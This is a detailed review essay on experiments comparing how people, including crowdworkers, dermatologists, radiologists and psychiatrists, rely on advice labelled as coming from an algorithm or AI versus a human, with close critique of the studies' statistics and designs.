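If Hou and Jung are right, people should favour an algorithm's advice over advice from humans with no particular expertise. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) is a much larger test of this, with about 1,500 people in three experiments. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd and received advice either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from "the average guess of 5000 other people". In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number.

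In the first experiment, each of 530 participants saw only one label. On easy photographs, participants gave the algorithm 0.11 more weight than the crowd (95% interval 0.06 to 0.16). The difference was about 0.04 larger on hard photographs, which had more people in them. Probably few participants missed the label, since it was in bold and Bogert and colleagues dropped only 21 of 611 recruits for failing the manipulation check.

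In the second experiment, 514 people saw both labels, and the algorithm's overall lead was 0.07. The lead came mostly from the hard photographs. On easy ones it was about 0.03, which could have been due to chance.

The other source was an average of 5,000 guesses, so the algorithm's lead can't be explained by a comparison with one unremarkable person. But the algorithm was described as trained on similar images, and the 5,000 people were not, so people may have preferred the algorithm because it was a machine or because it sounded better prepared. It's also unclear from the experiments how the algorithm would have done against a professional who counts crowds for the police.

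In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the correct number. These errors reduced the weight people gave the crowd's advice by 0.11 and the weight they gave the algorithm's by about 0.14. The algorithm lost slightly more, but people still gave its advice more weight than the crowd's. Such errors could reduce an adviser's weight more if the adviser is labeled an "expert", because people expect more of an expert.

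### Pedigree and errors

Researchers who study how people work with machines call an adviser's stated level of expertise its *pedigree*. Changing a machine adviser's pedigree lets them test directly what the mediation analysis could only suggest.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for a target in radar images with advice from a detection system. Half of the students read that the system was highly advanced and had superior test scores. The others read that it was obsolete and had inferior scores. Both systems gave advice of the same quality, along with a confidence rating for the presence of a target.

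Describing the system as an expert or a novice had no clear effect when the images were clear. When the images were poor and the system was 50% confident, students with the "expert" system reported a target on 15.7 of 24 images, compared with 12.8 for the "novice" system. They also reported a target in 68% of the images that had none, compared with 58%. The expert description therefore increased over-reliance, at least when people couldn't see well enough to judge for themselves. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009), a dissertation with 115 participants and a similar task, also found that the expert description led to more false alarms.

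Even an unflattering description can raise trust. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan reports an experiment with 40 students. Some read how a luggage-screening system worked and that it was new and had yet to establish its credibility, while the others read only that an automated system would help them. Average trust was 6.90 among those who read the description and 5.59 among the rest, a larger gap than that between a system that was right 90% of the time and one that was right 70% of the time (6.72 against 5.77). Comparing an "expert" with an adviser about whom people know nothing may therefore overstate the effect of expertise, because part of the gap may come from having any description at all.

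In Madhavan and Wiegmann's (2007) experiment, as Spain describes it, participants screened 200 images of luggage for forbidden items. Depending on the group, the adviser was a human or a machine, was described as a novice or an expert, and was right 70% or 90% of the time. Participants trusted advisers described as experts more than those described as novices.

When the machines were right only 70% of the time, people at first followed the one described as an expert more than the one described as a novice. By the end they followed the novice machine more and thought it was more accurate, although the two were equally accurate. When the machines were right 90% of the time, people still thought the expert machine was more accurate. Spain's explanation is that people expect an expert machine to be nearly perfect, so they notice its mistakes and forgive them less readily.

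Madhavan's 2005 dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, compares human and machine advisers in a luggage-screening experiment of the same design. The two works overlap so much that it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence. People relied more on novice machines than on novice humans, but after errors they relied less on expert machines than on expert humans. Their trust ratings were always higher for machines, so ratings alone would not have shown this lower reliance on expert machines.

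Other experiments do not consistently find that people turn away most from expert machines after errors. Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues (2016), in *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, described both a human and a machine as experts at luggage screening, and had both raise false alarms that made their advice wrong 40% of the time. The researchers expected people to turn away from the machine more, but bad advice reduced use of the human's advice more. This is weak evidence, because each group had only 12 people. In a forecasting experiment with 87 people, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller found no algorithm aversion immediately after bad advice.

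Dijkstra (1999), whose work Spain also describes, found that people deciding three legal cases kept following an "expert" computer system that was always wrong, even though they also had an attorney's notes that were always right. But Dijkstra did not include a system described as less expert, so the experiment can't show that the word "expert" was responsible. The participants may also have had no way of discovering the errors, whereas people in the luggage experiments could compare advice with outcomes over many trials.

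### Does "expert" matter more than "human"?

Separating the effect of expertise from the effect of being human requires at least four versions of the same advice, credited to an ordinary human, an expert human, an ordinary machine and an expert machine. Comparing expert and ordinary sources of the same kind shows the effect of expertise, and comparing humans and machines at the same level of expertise shows the effect of being human. If the difference between humans and machines changes with the level of expertise, there is no single answer to whether people prefer humans or machines. A fifth version with no label would show whether a description raises or lowers reliance.

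Hou and Jung's third experiment has three of these four versions. The worker and the AI were described as having the same record of outscoring most earlier participants, but the AI received 0.20 more weight. The random computer also received 0.12 more than the random person, but this difference was not significant. So when the descriptions matched, being human seems, if anything, to have been a disadvantage. Calling the humans experts more than offset this disadvantage, as the experts received 0.28 more weight than the worker.

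Replacing "AI" with "a group of experts" combines these two changes. Being human subtracts 0.20 and being expert adds 0.28, for a net gain of 0.08 (rough 95% interval −0.05 to +0.21). Because the interval includes zero, the experiment can't establish that expertise had the larger effect. The experts were also a group, while the worker was one person, so some of the 0.28 may come from there being several people. The experiment didn't include an AI described as expert, so it doesn't show whether the word "expert" would help a machine as much as it helps a human.

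Madhavan and Wiegmann compared human and machine advisers, each described as either a novice or an expert. Whether people preferred the human or the machine depended on that description and on whether they had seen the adviser make errors. The result supports Hou and Jung's view that asking whether people prefer humans or machines in general is not very useful. It does not support the idea that a more expert description always helps, because the expert machine eventually lost its advantage.

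Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, provide the best evidence that being human matters in its own right. Their participants chose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs, with help from a human and an automated adviser, each described as more or less expert. People generally trusted the human more, and trusted the machine more only when it was described as far more expert. If only expertise mattered, a small advantage should have been enough for people to trust the machine more. Trust also strongly predicted whose advice people relied on.

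However, this kind of task does not isolate the effect of the label. *In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, describes an earlier version in which the advisers' pedigrees did not vary. An intelligence officer recommended one route in a 30-second video, while the automated tool was a map that favoured another. A preference for the officer could therefore come from the video or his reasons, not only from his being human. Among the 126 students, those who saw the situation as riskier also tended to trust the officer more. If danger makes people turn to a human, this may help explain why the human had the advantage in the convoy task but not in the task of counting green triangles.

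## Crowdworkers and dermatologists given identical predictions

People have their own ideas about what machines and humans are good at, whatever a label says about expertise. Someone might trust a computer to date a painting but not to recognise a joke. In experiments with more than 1,100 crowdworkers from the recruitment site Prolific, Vodrahalli and colleagues tested whether such beliefs influence how people respond to a source label.

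Each group of participants in the main experiment did one of four tasks. They judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a picture showed, whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, or whether a person described in census data earned at least $50,000 a year. For each of 32 items, they marked their answer on a slider that ran from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other, then saw advice on the same scale and answered again. Confident correct answers raised their bonus and confident wrong ones lowered it. They got no feedback during the task.

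Some participants read that the advice came from human labelers, and others that it came from an AI algorithm trained for the task. In both cases, the advice was based on the average of about 50 people's answers, so the human source was a group of peers rather than an expert. The researchers left half of the advice unchanged, moved a quarter of it towards the correct answer by 20% of the slider's width, and moved the remaining quarter the same distance away from it.

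Both groups read that their source was about 80% accurate and had to answer a question about that figure correctly before starting. The advice was right 73% to 81% of the time, depending on the task.

### Which label people acted on

For the activation rate, Vodrahalli and colleagues counted an answer as changed if it moved by at least the width of the slider's handle, or 3.5% of the slider's width. Moves away from the advice also counted, so the rate measures how often people reacted to the advice rather than how often they followed it.

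| | Art | Cities | Census | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 147 | 94 | 98 | 97 |
| Activation rate, AI label | 52.3% | 54.5% | 47.5% | 34.0% |
| Activation rate, human label | 46.0% | 48.2% | 41.8% | 39.8% |
| Expected to do better | AI (66.7%) | AI (62.0%) | AI (66.0%) | Human (80.0%) |
| Gain in accuracy, AI label (points) | 11.8 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Gain in accuracy, human label (points) | 7.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

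The percentages in the fourth row are probably shares of participants. The paper's main text describes them as averages on a scale, but its appendix treats them as percentages of people.

In all four tasks, people changed their answers more often when the advice was labeled as coming from the source that participants generally expected to do better. They changed their answers about six points more often with the AI label in three tasks, and about six points less often in the sarcasm task. This pattern is suggestive, but four tasks are too few to establish it. The sarcasm task was also the only one that involved reading text, so something else about it could explain the reversal.

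The label also affected how much people gained from the advice. Participants in the art task improved by 4.7 points more when they thought the same advice came from an AI. In the sarcasm task, people reacted more often to advice labeled as human but gained no more from it. Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute this to the advice being wrong on more items in the sarcasm task.

### Beliefs about who is better at the task

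Differences between individuals provide better evidence about the role of beliefs than four task averages. After finishing, participants marked on a slider whether they thought an AI or the average person would do better at the task. Vodrahalli and colleagues turned each response into a score that was positive if the person favoured the source they had been assigned. They used a logistic regression to estimate how this belief and other factors affected the odds that someone would change an answer. The regression allowed for answers changing more often for some people and items than for others.

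The coefficient for belief was 0.244 ± 0.059. The paper doesn't clearly define the number after the ±, which readers need to judge significance. Vodrahalli and colleagues say they have too little data to call a coefficient of 0.101 ± 0.100 in the Asian sample an effect, and they treat 0.088 ± 0.052 as non-significant. If the ± marked a 95% interval, both ranges would exclude zero, the first only barely. Their statements make sense if the number is a standard error, because the 95% interval would then extend about twice as far and include zero.

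On that reading, the interval for belief runs from 0.13 to 0.36, which excludes zero. A belief one standard deviation more favourable to the assigned source was associated with 28% higher odds of changing an answer, for example a chance of about 51% instead of 45%.

Once the model accounted for belief, the coefficient for the AI label was 0.162 ± 0.134, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.42. People showed no clear general preference for either source, but the interval includes a sizeable preference for AI.

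The model also casts some doubt on the differences within single tasks, which Vodrahalli and colleagues call statistically significant. In the art task, the gap between 46.0% and 52.3% corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.25. When they fitted the model to that task alone, the standard error for the label was 0.278, which is larger than that coefficient. As in Zhang's study, thousands of answers did little to reduce the standard error because each person saw only one label.

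Other factors had clearer effects than the label. People were less likely to change an answer when they were already confident (−0.584 ± 0.025) or when the advice agreed with them (−1.555 ± 0.051). Part of the effect of agreement comes from the slider, because someone already at the end can't move further towards advice that agrees. More confident advice made people more likely to change their answers (0.218 ± 0.024).

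Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a model to predict how people take up AI advice and used it to adjust how confident the advice appeared. Advice that overstated the AI's confidence could make people's final answers more accurate and more confident. Designers may therefore be able to change reliance by changing how confident a prediction appears, without changing who gets the credit for it.

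It is less certain that belief caused people to use the advice. As with expert power in Hou and Jung's experiments, the researchers didn't control people's beliefs and mostly asked about them afterwards, so using the advice could have shaped the beliefs. The question also differed slightly between groups. People shown the AI label compared "the AI" they had just seen with the average person, while the others compared AI in general with the average person.

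Vodrahalli and colleagues checked whether participants' beliefs came before the task or resulted from it by asking some participants in the art and sarcasm tasks about their beliefs both before and after. They found no systematic change, but they based this on a line fitted with a method that disregards outliers, and people whose beliefs changed a lot are likely to be outliers. A second check is more convincing because it used the beliefs people stated before starting, and these still predicted whether people changed their answers.

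Other researchers have found that preferring human or algorithmic advice makes little difference to how people use it. The forecasters studied by Himmelstein and Budescu preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but they were influenced by how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people chose their own adviser before deciding whether to change their forecasts of political events. They tended to choose a combination of human and algorithm when one was available, but the source they chose made no detectable difference to how they revised their forecasts.

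*The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* may help explain the conflict. Its participants expected a system that combined human and algorithm to be more accurate than either alone, but they didn't use its advice more. But among people given the same source, those who thought it more accurate used its advice more. A person's own expectation may therefore predict reliance even when the average expectation about a kind of source does not. Another possible explanation is that people who are generally open to advice both rate their adviser highly and use its advice, whatever the label.

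### Whether people move and how far

Vodrahalli and colleagues explain their results with an *activation-integration model*. A person first decides whether to use the advice at all (activation), and those who use it then decide how much to change their answer (integration). They claim that the source label affects the first decision but not the second. For example, a person who doubts that computers understand sarcasm would ignore the AI more often, but would change their answer about as much as anyone else when they did use its advice.

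To test this, they took only the answers that people had changed and compared the distributions of weight on advice under the two labels. The distributions did not differ significantly in any of the four tasks. They required a p-value below 0.01, which is stricter than the usual 0.05 and makes a modest difference easier to miss.

They also fitted a second regression to the changed answers. Its coefficients were −0.023 ± 0.016 for the AI label and 0.001 ± 0.008 for belief, neither significant. But this regression measured how much more confident people became in their original answer, not how far they moved towards the advice. Moving towards the advice raises that confidence if the advice agrees with the original answer and lowers it if the advice disagrees. If a label made people move further in both cases, the two effects could therefore cancel out. The small coefficients are only weak evidence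 that the label doesn't affect how far people move.

Both analyses also leave out everyone who didn't move, which can distort the comparison. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but if the label affects who moves, the people who remain in each group are no longer alike. Suppose that 46 out of 100 people would change their answer under either label, and that 6 others would do so only under the AI label. The 46 move 60% of the way towards the advice under the human label and 65% under the AI label. The 6 move only 20% of the way under the AI label. The average among people who moved is then about 60% under both labels, even though all 52 move further under the AI label.

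Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that this kind of bias can be any size and in either direction. It arises whenever researchers select or adjust for something that the treatment may have affected. They found that 35 of 75 political-science experiments published in three leading journals from 2012 to 2014 did this. Adjusting for a belief measured after the task carries the same risk, so the coefficient for the AI label in the first regression may also be biased.

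Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, analyzes a case with almost the same structure. Researchers had emailed American election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the Latino emails and 70.5% of the others, a gap about as large as those in activation rates. Replies to Latino names were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly, a difference that could have been due to chance. When Coppock kept every email in the comparison by counting missing replies as not friendly, the difference grew to 6.1 points and became statistically significant. For officials who would have answered either name, the data alone were consistent with any effect from a 66-point decrease in friendliness to a 65-point increase.

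The equivalent solution for advice is to count an unchanged answer as a weight of 0 and average over everyone, which is how researchers usually calculate weight on advice. As an illustration, if people who changed their answers in the art task moved 60% of the way to the advice under both labels, the average weights would be about 0.31 for the AI and 0.28 for the human. That gap of about 0.03 would be much smaller than the 0.12 to 0.16 that Logg and colleagues found.

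*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) replots the data from the four tasks to show how people's second answers related to their first. The patterns look similar under the two labels, which the paper calls suggestive evidence that people may not respond differently to them. But a six-point difference in how often people changed their answers would be hard to see in such a plot, especially if the sarcasm answers partly offset the others.

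There is also evidence from other experiments that the label affects a quick first choice. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) use a model in which people first choose to ignore the advice, copy it exactly or compromise. Only those who compromise then decide how far to move. When they reanalysed the experiments of Logg and colleagues, they found that algorithm appreciation came from the first choice. Both lay and expert participants were more likely to copy an algorithm's advice outright.

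This supports the idea of two stages, but not quite the claim that everyone who moves goes equally far. In the activation-integration model, someone who copies the advice exactly has moved the full distance, so if a label makes more people copy the advice, the average distance among those who move can rise as well. But copying is fairly rare overall. In Helmer, Ventura and colleagues' *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis of 49 judge-advisor studies, compromise was the most common response, although ignoring the advice was more common in some studies.

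### Other countries and other stated accuracies

Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the art and sarcasm tasks with 174 people in the UK and 198 in Asia. As in the US, most participants expected the AI to be better at art and humans to be better at sarcasm. The researchers also repeated the art task with Americans, giving them the same advice but telling them it was 65% or 95% accurate instead of 80%.

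For each sample, the table shows how strongly belief in the assigned source predicted whether people changed their answers. The 80% group is the original art sample, so it is also included in the first row.

| Sample | People | Coefficient for belief | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all four tasks | 436 | 0.244 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| UK, art and sarcasm | 174 | 0.217 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| Asia, art and sarcasm | 198 | 0.101 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
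| US, art, "65% accurate" | 103 | −0.003 | −0.35 to 0.34 |
| US, art, "80% accurate" | 147 | 0.223 | −0.07 to 0.52 |
| US, art, "95% accurate" | 104 | −0.222 | −0.53 to 0.08 |

The British result narrowly replicates the original finding. The Asian result is compatible both with no effect and with an effect as large as the American one, so it neither confirms nor contradicts that finding. A single figure for "Asia" is also hard to interpret because the sample included people from many countries, including India, China, Vietnam and the Philippines.

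The results for stated accuracy are harder to reconcile with the model. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that stated accuracy may change how much people's beliefs matter. This is plausible because someone who reads that an adviser is right 95% of the time may stop caring what kind of adviser it is. But none of the three coefficients differs significantly from zero, and a single task with about a hundred people per group can't show whether the changes in sign are real. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* reports a clearer result on a related question. Stating an adviser's accuracy made people use its advice more, whether the adviser was a human expert, an algorithm or a combination.

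One result in the 80% group goes against the claim that labels don't matter once people decide to change their answers. In the regression on changed answers, the AI label had a coefficient of −0.082 ± 0.039, significant at the 5% level. People who thought the advice came from an AI ended up less confident in their original answers. With so many coefficients, this could easily be a chance finding, and the label had no significant effect in the corresponding regressions for the other samples.

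### Dermatologists and a real model

The crowdworkers judged everyday matters with advice that no AI had produced. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 37 practising dermatologists, who were mostly in the US and had 8.6 years' experience on average. The dermatologists looked at a photograph of a skin lesion, marked on a slider whether they would biopsy it, saw advice and answered again. All the advice came from a real image-recognition model, even when it was labelled "human", and the model was right on 83.3% of the images.

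| | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| Activation rate | 29.7% | 29.8% |

Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that these dermatologists did not differentiate between human and AI advice, and note that radiologists in an earlier chest X-ray experiment also benefited similarly from both. The two activation rates are almost identical, but with so few dermatologists this could be a coincidence. The coefficient for the AI label was 0.143 ± 0.602, so its 95% interval runs from −1.04 to 1.32. If 29.8% of answers change under the human label, that interval means that very roughly 13% to 61% would change under the AI label.

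A simpler calculation gives a narrower range but the same conclusion. If about half of the dermatologists saw each label and their individual activation rates typically differed from the average by 20 points, the 95% interval for the difference between the labels would extend about 13 points in either direction. The experiment could easily have missed a six-point difference like those among the crowdworkers, or even a ten-point difference.

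It also provides little evidence about the role of belief, because the coefficient (−0.283 ± 0.427) is far too uncertain to interpret. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe its sign as consistent with their earlier results, but it is the opposite of the sign they found for American crowdworkers' decisions to change an answer. The clearest personal difference was that more experienced dermatologists changed their answers less often (−0.845 ± 0.411), though this only just reached significance.

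*Learning from an Unknown DGP* points out that an adviser whose recommendations match an AI's is not a typical human adviser. When a model's predictions are credited to a human, a dermatologist who knows what mistakes colleagues tend to make might find some of the advice odd and begin to doubt that it came from a human.

The human credited with the predictions was also a stranger. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that doctors usually get human advice from a colleague they know and trust. Even a much larger experiment with the same labels would not show whether dermatologists would rely more on a model's prediction if they thought it came from such a colleague.

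## Physicians reading chest X-rays

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited about seven times as many doctors as the dermatology experiment did and deliberately gave each of them some wrong advice. This let them also test whether the label affected how well doctors caught mistakes.

### Dr. Johnson and CHEST-AI

The participants, all practising in the US or Canada, were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each doctor reviewed eight real X-rays online, each with a short patient history and advice consisting of findings and a main diagnosis.

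Human experts wrote all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained deep-learning model, and the others read that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Each doctor saw the same label throughout. Both descriptions said the source performed "on par with experts in the field", which makes the comparison fairer than one between an expert and a machine of unknown quality.

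For each doctor, the advice was correct on six cases and wrong on two, chosen at random. The wrong advice came with plausible findings to support it.

The doctors answered four questions about each piece of advice on seven-point scales: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. Gaube and colleagues averaged the four answers into a rating of the advice's quality. This rating is broader than trust because it also includes agreement and something close to intended reliance.

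| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 138 | 127 |
| Higher rating under the human label (points) | 0.53 (p = 0.001) | 0.22 (p = 0.165) |
| Lower rating when the advice was wrong (points) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Effect of the label on diagnostic accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.183) | Not significant (p = 0.081) |
| Wrong both times the advice was wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
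| Right both times the advice was wrong | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher when they thought Dr. Johnson had written it, and the other physicians rated it 0.22 points higher. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion, but the difference between the groups is uncertain (0.31 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.12 to +0.74). The other physicians may have had the same preference in a weaker form.

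### What counted as an accurate diagnosis

Neither group's diagnoses were significantly more accurate under one label than under the other. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of reliance in this experiment, so this result does not show that the doctors relied equally on both sources.

Gaube and colleagues scored doctors' accuracy only by whether they agreed with the advice. Doctors could agree with the advised diagnosis, agree with a slight modification, or disagree and type in a different diagnosis. Either kind of agreement counted as a correct diagnosis when the advice was correct, and disagreement counted as correct when the advice was wrong, whatever the doctor typed in.

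Suppose one label makes doctors agree with advice 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is correct or wrong. They score 10 points higher on the six cases with correct advice and 10 points lower on the two with wrong advice, so their overall accuracy rises by 5 points. If half the advice had been wrong, their accuracy would not have changed.

If doctors rely more on one source, its label should help them when the advice is correct and hurt them when it is wrong. An effect on reliance should therefore be easier to see in the interaction between the label and the correctness of the advice, but this interaction was not significant for the radiologists (p = 0.394) or the other physicians (p = 0.105).

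These results make a very large effect unlikely, but they are still compatible with one of ten percentage points. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, the 95% intervals allow the odds of agreeing with the advice to be up to 1.6 times as high under one label as under the other for radiologists, and up to 1.75 times as high for the other physicians. If half of the radiologists accepted a piece of advice under one label, odds 1.6 times as high would mean that 62% accepted it under the other.

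The doctors also gave no answer before they saw the advice, so nobody can calculate a weight on advice or an activation rate. As with the bank customers, some who agreed with the advice would have made the same choice anyway. The label could affect only the other doctors' choices, which makes any effect on agreement smaller.

### Over-reliance under both labels

Each doctor received two pieces of wrong advice, so the last two rows of the table show how often they accepted it. Radiologists accepted about half of the wrong advice, and the other physicians accepted about 62%. Accuracy was lower when the advice was wrong than when it was correct, by about 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the others.

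The scoring can't explain differences this large. A doctor who ignored the advice and correctly diagnosed 70% of cases would score 70% when the advice was correct and at least 70% when it was wrong, because any diagnosis other than the advised one then counted as correct. The advice must therefore have influenced many doctors. But no group diagnosed the cases without advice, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from wrong advice lowering accuracy and how much from correct advice raising it.

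Wrong advice made an especially large difference in two cases where doctors had to check behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas where they often miss problems. Gaube and colleagues suggest that seeing a diagnosis first anchors doctors to it and leads them to look for signs that fit. They point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice.

Some evidence suggests that answering first protects doctors from wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then answered again. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time. But when they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time, so answering first may also make doctors ignore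 good advice. The two experiments differed in many other ways, though, and the 85.6% leaves out cases the dermatologists had got wrong on their own.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which clinicians also accepted half of an AI's wrong recommendations (374 of 748). The 68 participants, 59 of them nurses, each judged recommendations for 21 imaginary patients, and 11 of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted this many wrong recommendations even though they learned after each case whether the AI had been right. They also rejected 16% of the correct ones. They rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale, so many of them had some doubts about advice they accepted.

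In another experiment, doctors had much more feedback and still did not fully correct an AI's mistake. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients, whom an AI had classified as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a drug. The drug worked equally well for both groups, and after each decision the physicians saw whether the patient had recovered. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second; the correct rating was 50 for both.

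*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI gave them bad advice with a convincing explanation. How often doctors over-rely on advice probably depends a lot on the task and on how easily they can spot the error. These other studies credited the advice only to an AI, so they can't show whether doctors would have made fewer mistakes if they had thought it came from a colleague.

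### Repeating the experiment with correct advice

Two years later, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues collected new data for *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), using the same X-rays and the same descriptions of CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson. This time, all the advice was correct, and half of each doctor's X-rays had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on.

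The researchers planned to recruit 256 doctors, but the main analysis covers 222. They dropped two of the eight cases because neither had arrows, in one case because the X-ray was normal and in the other because of a technical problem.

Because the advice was always correct, a doctor's accuracy was the share of advice they accepted. Any difference in accuracy between the labels is therefore a difference in agreement with the advice. Again, there is no answer from before the doctors saw the advice to compare it with.

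Gaube and colleagues report that, for X-rays without arrows, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high under the AI label (odds ratio 2.10, 95% interval 1.22 to 3.59, p = 0.007). The odds are the chance of getting the diagnosis right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. The regression also has an interaction term for the AI label combined with arrows, with an odds ratio of 0.57, so the label's odds ratio for X-rays with arrows is 2.10 × 0.57 = 1.20.

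The table shows the odds ratios as predicted accuracy for a typical case, an internal or emergency medicine physician who is just starting out and has average attitudes to AI.

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray without arrows | 85% | 92% |
| X-ray with arrows | 93% | 94% |

The AI label adds seven points without arrows but only one with them. Perhaps the arrows already gave doctors the reassurance they would otherwise have taken from the label. But this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.139 for the interaction). Doctors' actual accuracy was lower than these predictions, partly because one case was much harder than the others.

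Gaube and colleagues found no significant advantage for the AI label within either specialty when they averaged over X-rays with and without arrows. Radiologists were 3.2 percentage points more accurate under the AI label (p = 0.155), and the other physicians were 4.2 points more accurate (p = 0.129).

These results don't contradict the odds ratio of 2.10. Each comparison uses only about half of the doctors, and averaging over X-rays with and without arrows reduces the odds ratio to about 1.6. The experiment is evidence that doctors accepted correct advice more often under the AI label when the X-rays had no arrows. It is much weaker evidence that radiologists or other physicians generally rely more on an AI than on a colleague.

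Gaube and colleagues also suspect that these doctors would have accepted wrong advice as readily as those in the earlier experiment. They suspect this because agreement with correct advice did not differ significantly between the experiments (p = 0.09). This is a weak argument because doctors who accept correct advice at similar rates may still differ in how well they spot errors.

### Ratings in the second experiment

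The lower ratings for AI advice did not recur. Gaube and colleagues write in the abstract that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but their results don't support this. In the regression for advice without arrows, the AI label raised ratings by only 0.03 points on the seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.25 (p = 0.771). Averaged over both kinds of X-ray, radiologists rated the AI's advice 0.02 points higher and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. In the discussion, they write that they found no convincing evidence of either algorithm aversion or algorithm appreciation in the ratings.

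They suggest that the two experiments had different results because doctors in the first one saw the AI make mistakes. To check this, they compared how doctors in each experiment rated correct advice without arrows. CHEST-AI's average rating was 4.96 in the first experiment and 5.28 in the second, while Dr. Johnson's was nearly the same in both (5.28 and 5.26).

This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' idea that people forgive machines less readily than humans. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, and they may have differed in ways Gaube and colleagues did not measure. A stronger test would compare each doctor's ratings before and after their first piece of wrong advice in the 2021 experiment, where the order was random.

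The radiologists were also more confident in their diagnoses under the AI label, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale (p < 0.0001). Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may expect an AI to read images differently, so its agreement confirms their view more than a colleague's would. The p-value probably overstates how certain the difference is. In the regression on all 222 doctors, which accounted for repeated ratings from each doctor, the label's effect had a standard error of 0.10. Radiologists were only about half of those doctors, so the standard error for them alone should be larger, but a p-value this low requires a smaller one. The test may have treated each radiologist's ratings as if they came from different people.

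### Why ratings and diagnoses differ

In the 2021 experiment, radiologists rated AI advice lower than human advice but did not rely on it detectably less. In the 2023 experiment, doctors rated the two similarly but accepted AI advice more often, at least when the advice came without arrows. Neither experiment supports using ratings to predict whose advice doctors will follow.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the rating difference in 2021 may have been too small to affect diagnoses. Radiologists' ratings of incorrect advice provide a rough check. They rated it 1.00 point lower than correct advice and accepted it about 40 percentage points less often. If acceptance always fell in proportion to ratings, the 0.53-point drop under the AI label would mean that radiologists accepted advice about 21 percentage points less often. The earlier calculation puts the difference at no more than about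 12 points for advice that half of the radiologists would accept. The small rating difference is therefore not a full explanation, unless rating differences caused by a label are less closely related to decisions than those caused by an error.

A radiologist who spots an error will quite likely both reject the diagnosis and give the advice a low rating, and one of the four rating questions was about how far they agreed with the findings. A label gives a radiologist no new reason to reject a particular diagnosis, but it may well affect whether they say they would consult an AI again.

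An experiment with psychiatrists provides some support for this explanation. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) showed 83 Canadian psychiatrists, more than half of them still in training, notes about an imaginary patient with depression. The psychiatrists also saw a summary of each note and a treatment recommendation, labeled as coming from either an AI or the patient's own psychiatrist. The texts were identical under both labels.

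On a five-point scale, the summaries received an average rating of 3.07 under the AI label and 3.48 under the psychiatrist label. For correct recommendations, the averages were 3.13 and 3.61. For incorrect recommendations, they were 1.75 and 1.86, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that laypeople also rated medical advice as less reliable when they thought an AI was involved.

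The label strongly affected how useful the psychiatrists found the summaries. It had a smaller effect on how accurate they rated them, and no significant effect on whether they thought the summaries included the important information. Maslej and colleagues suggest that people rely on general impressions of AI unless a question makes them compare the advice with the notes. Diagnosing from an X-ray also requires doctors to compare advice with evidence, which could be why the label affected diagnoses less than ratings.

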